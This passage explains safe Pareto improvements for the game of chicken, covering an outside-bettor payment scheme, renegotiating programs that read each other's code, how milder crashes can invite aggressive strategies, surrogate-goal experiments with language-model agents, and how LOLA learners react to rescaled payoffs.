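The drivers have no unarmed version of their contest, and a theorem in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's 2026 paper rules out a safe improvement that relies only on payments between them. For the new game to be strategically the same, each driver's new payoffs must be a rising linear function of the old ones. Mutual swerving already gives the highest possible total, 60, so neither driver can get more than 30 from it without the other getting less. That payoff must therefore stay at 30. But a linear function that keeps 30 fixed and raises −30 must lower the winner's 40.

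The same paper proposes adding an outside bettor. The drivers play a token game and promise that both will actually swerve, whatever its result. They then use payments to reproduce the payoffs of the original game, and anything left over goes to the bettor, who paid in advance for the right to it.

| Result of the token game | Drivers' payoffs before the bettor's advance | Payment to the bettor |
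|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 30, 30 | 0 |
| One goes straight | 40 and 0 | 20 |
| Both go straight | −30, −30 | 120 |

If the bettor expects the mixed equilibrium, the right is worth 15. The drivers split this sum, so each averages 22.5 + 7.5 = 30, as much as if both had always swerved. There are no real crashes, although a driver can still lose as much money as a crash would have cost. Avoiding real crashes would also protect bystanders, who might otherwise bear part of the loss.

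The scheme assumes that the drivers can pay such sums and that payoffs convert into money. Drivers could also manipulate it by committing to go straight before the sale, which would raise the price because the bettor would expect larger payments. Sauerberg and Oesterheld therefore rule out earlier commitments. They also keep the price hidden until after play so that the drivers can't learn from it how the bettor expects them to play.

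### Programs that renegotiate

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) considers agents that can read each other's code. Each agent has a default program and a list of outcomes it would accept instead of a bad result. The agents first work out what their defaults would do against each other. If the result is inefficient, they look for an outcome on both lists and play it. If there is none, they follow their defaults.

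Agents could still disagree about which improvement to accept. DiGiovanni and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, each side is willing to renegotiate at least to the point where both get their lowest payoff from any efficient outcome. In chicken, that payoff is S, so each driver is guaranteed 0 instead of −30. The guarantee is modest because a driver can already secure 0 by swerving, but a driver who renegotiates keeps the chance of winning 40. It also applies to average payoffs, so the drivers could get 0 each from a lottery with an even chance of mutual swerving and a crash.

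The result assumes that each side can read the other's code precisely, that both choose their programs independently, and that neither expects the other to punish it for being willing to renegotiate.

### When a milder crash invites aggression

The last assumption matters because the risk of crashing helps restrain aggressive agents. Suppose renegotiation gives two shapers 0 each whenever they would have crashed, and leaves all other payoffs unchanged. A principal then never does worse by fielding a shaper. If all principals do so, they all get 0, but they would average 12 if a crash still gave each side a payoff of −30 and 40% of principals fielded shapers. An improvement that is safe when strategies are fixed can therefore make everyone worse off if it changes which strategies people choose.

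The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, discusses this problem in a research agenda on safe Pareto improvements. It considers two conditions that an agent's opponents might insist on. The first is that the agent demands no more than it would have if its opponent had refused the improvement. The second is that the agent demands no more than it would have if it had known in advance that the opponent would refuse. A principal that fields a shaper because it expects opponents to accept a milder crash violates the second condition, even if the shaper then treats all opponents alike.

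The agenda suggests that the order of decisions may therefore matter. If a principal first gives its agent a reason to treat the milder conflict as real, and then lets the agent set the demands, the agent has no reason to inflate them.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can respond to a threat to burn money, which is harmless, as they would to an equally costly threat to harm their principal. In 101 scenarios, simply instructing the model to do this worked much less well than two other methods. The first fine-tuned the model on its own responses to ordinary threats. The second used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The last prompt didn't mention the original threat, so the model had no reason to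 dismiss it as harmless. The separate prompts also had the fewest side effects. The scenarios involved one-sided threats rather than games of chicken, but the agreement between the two countries needs the same ability.

Learning agents may also play strategically identical games differently. LOLA's corrections grow with the square of the payoffs, while its naive term grows linearly. Suppose both drivers go straight 90% of the time, with policies stored as log-odds and a look-ahead rate of 1. First-order LOLA's total push is +3.8, towards going straight. If a token game halves all the payoffs, the push becomes −5.5, towards swerving, although the game is strategically the same. The agreement between the two countries avoids this problem because it leaves the payoffs that the delegates act on unchanged, and the outside bettor's scheme avoids it because it only adds a constant.

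None of these safe improvements gives a learner back the surplus that a shaper captures. If one side goes straight and the other has learned to yield, there is no crash to replace, so the payoffs remain 40 and 0 unless an outside bettor adds the same amount to both.
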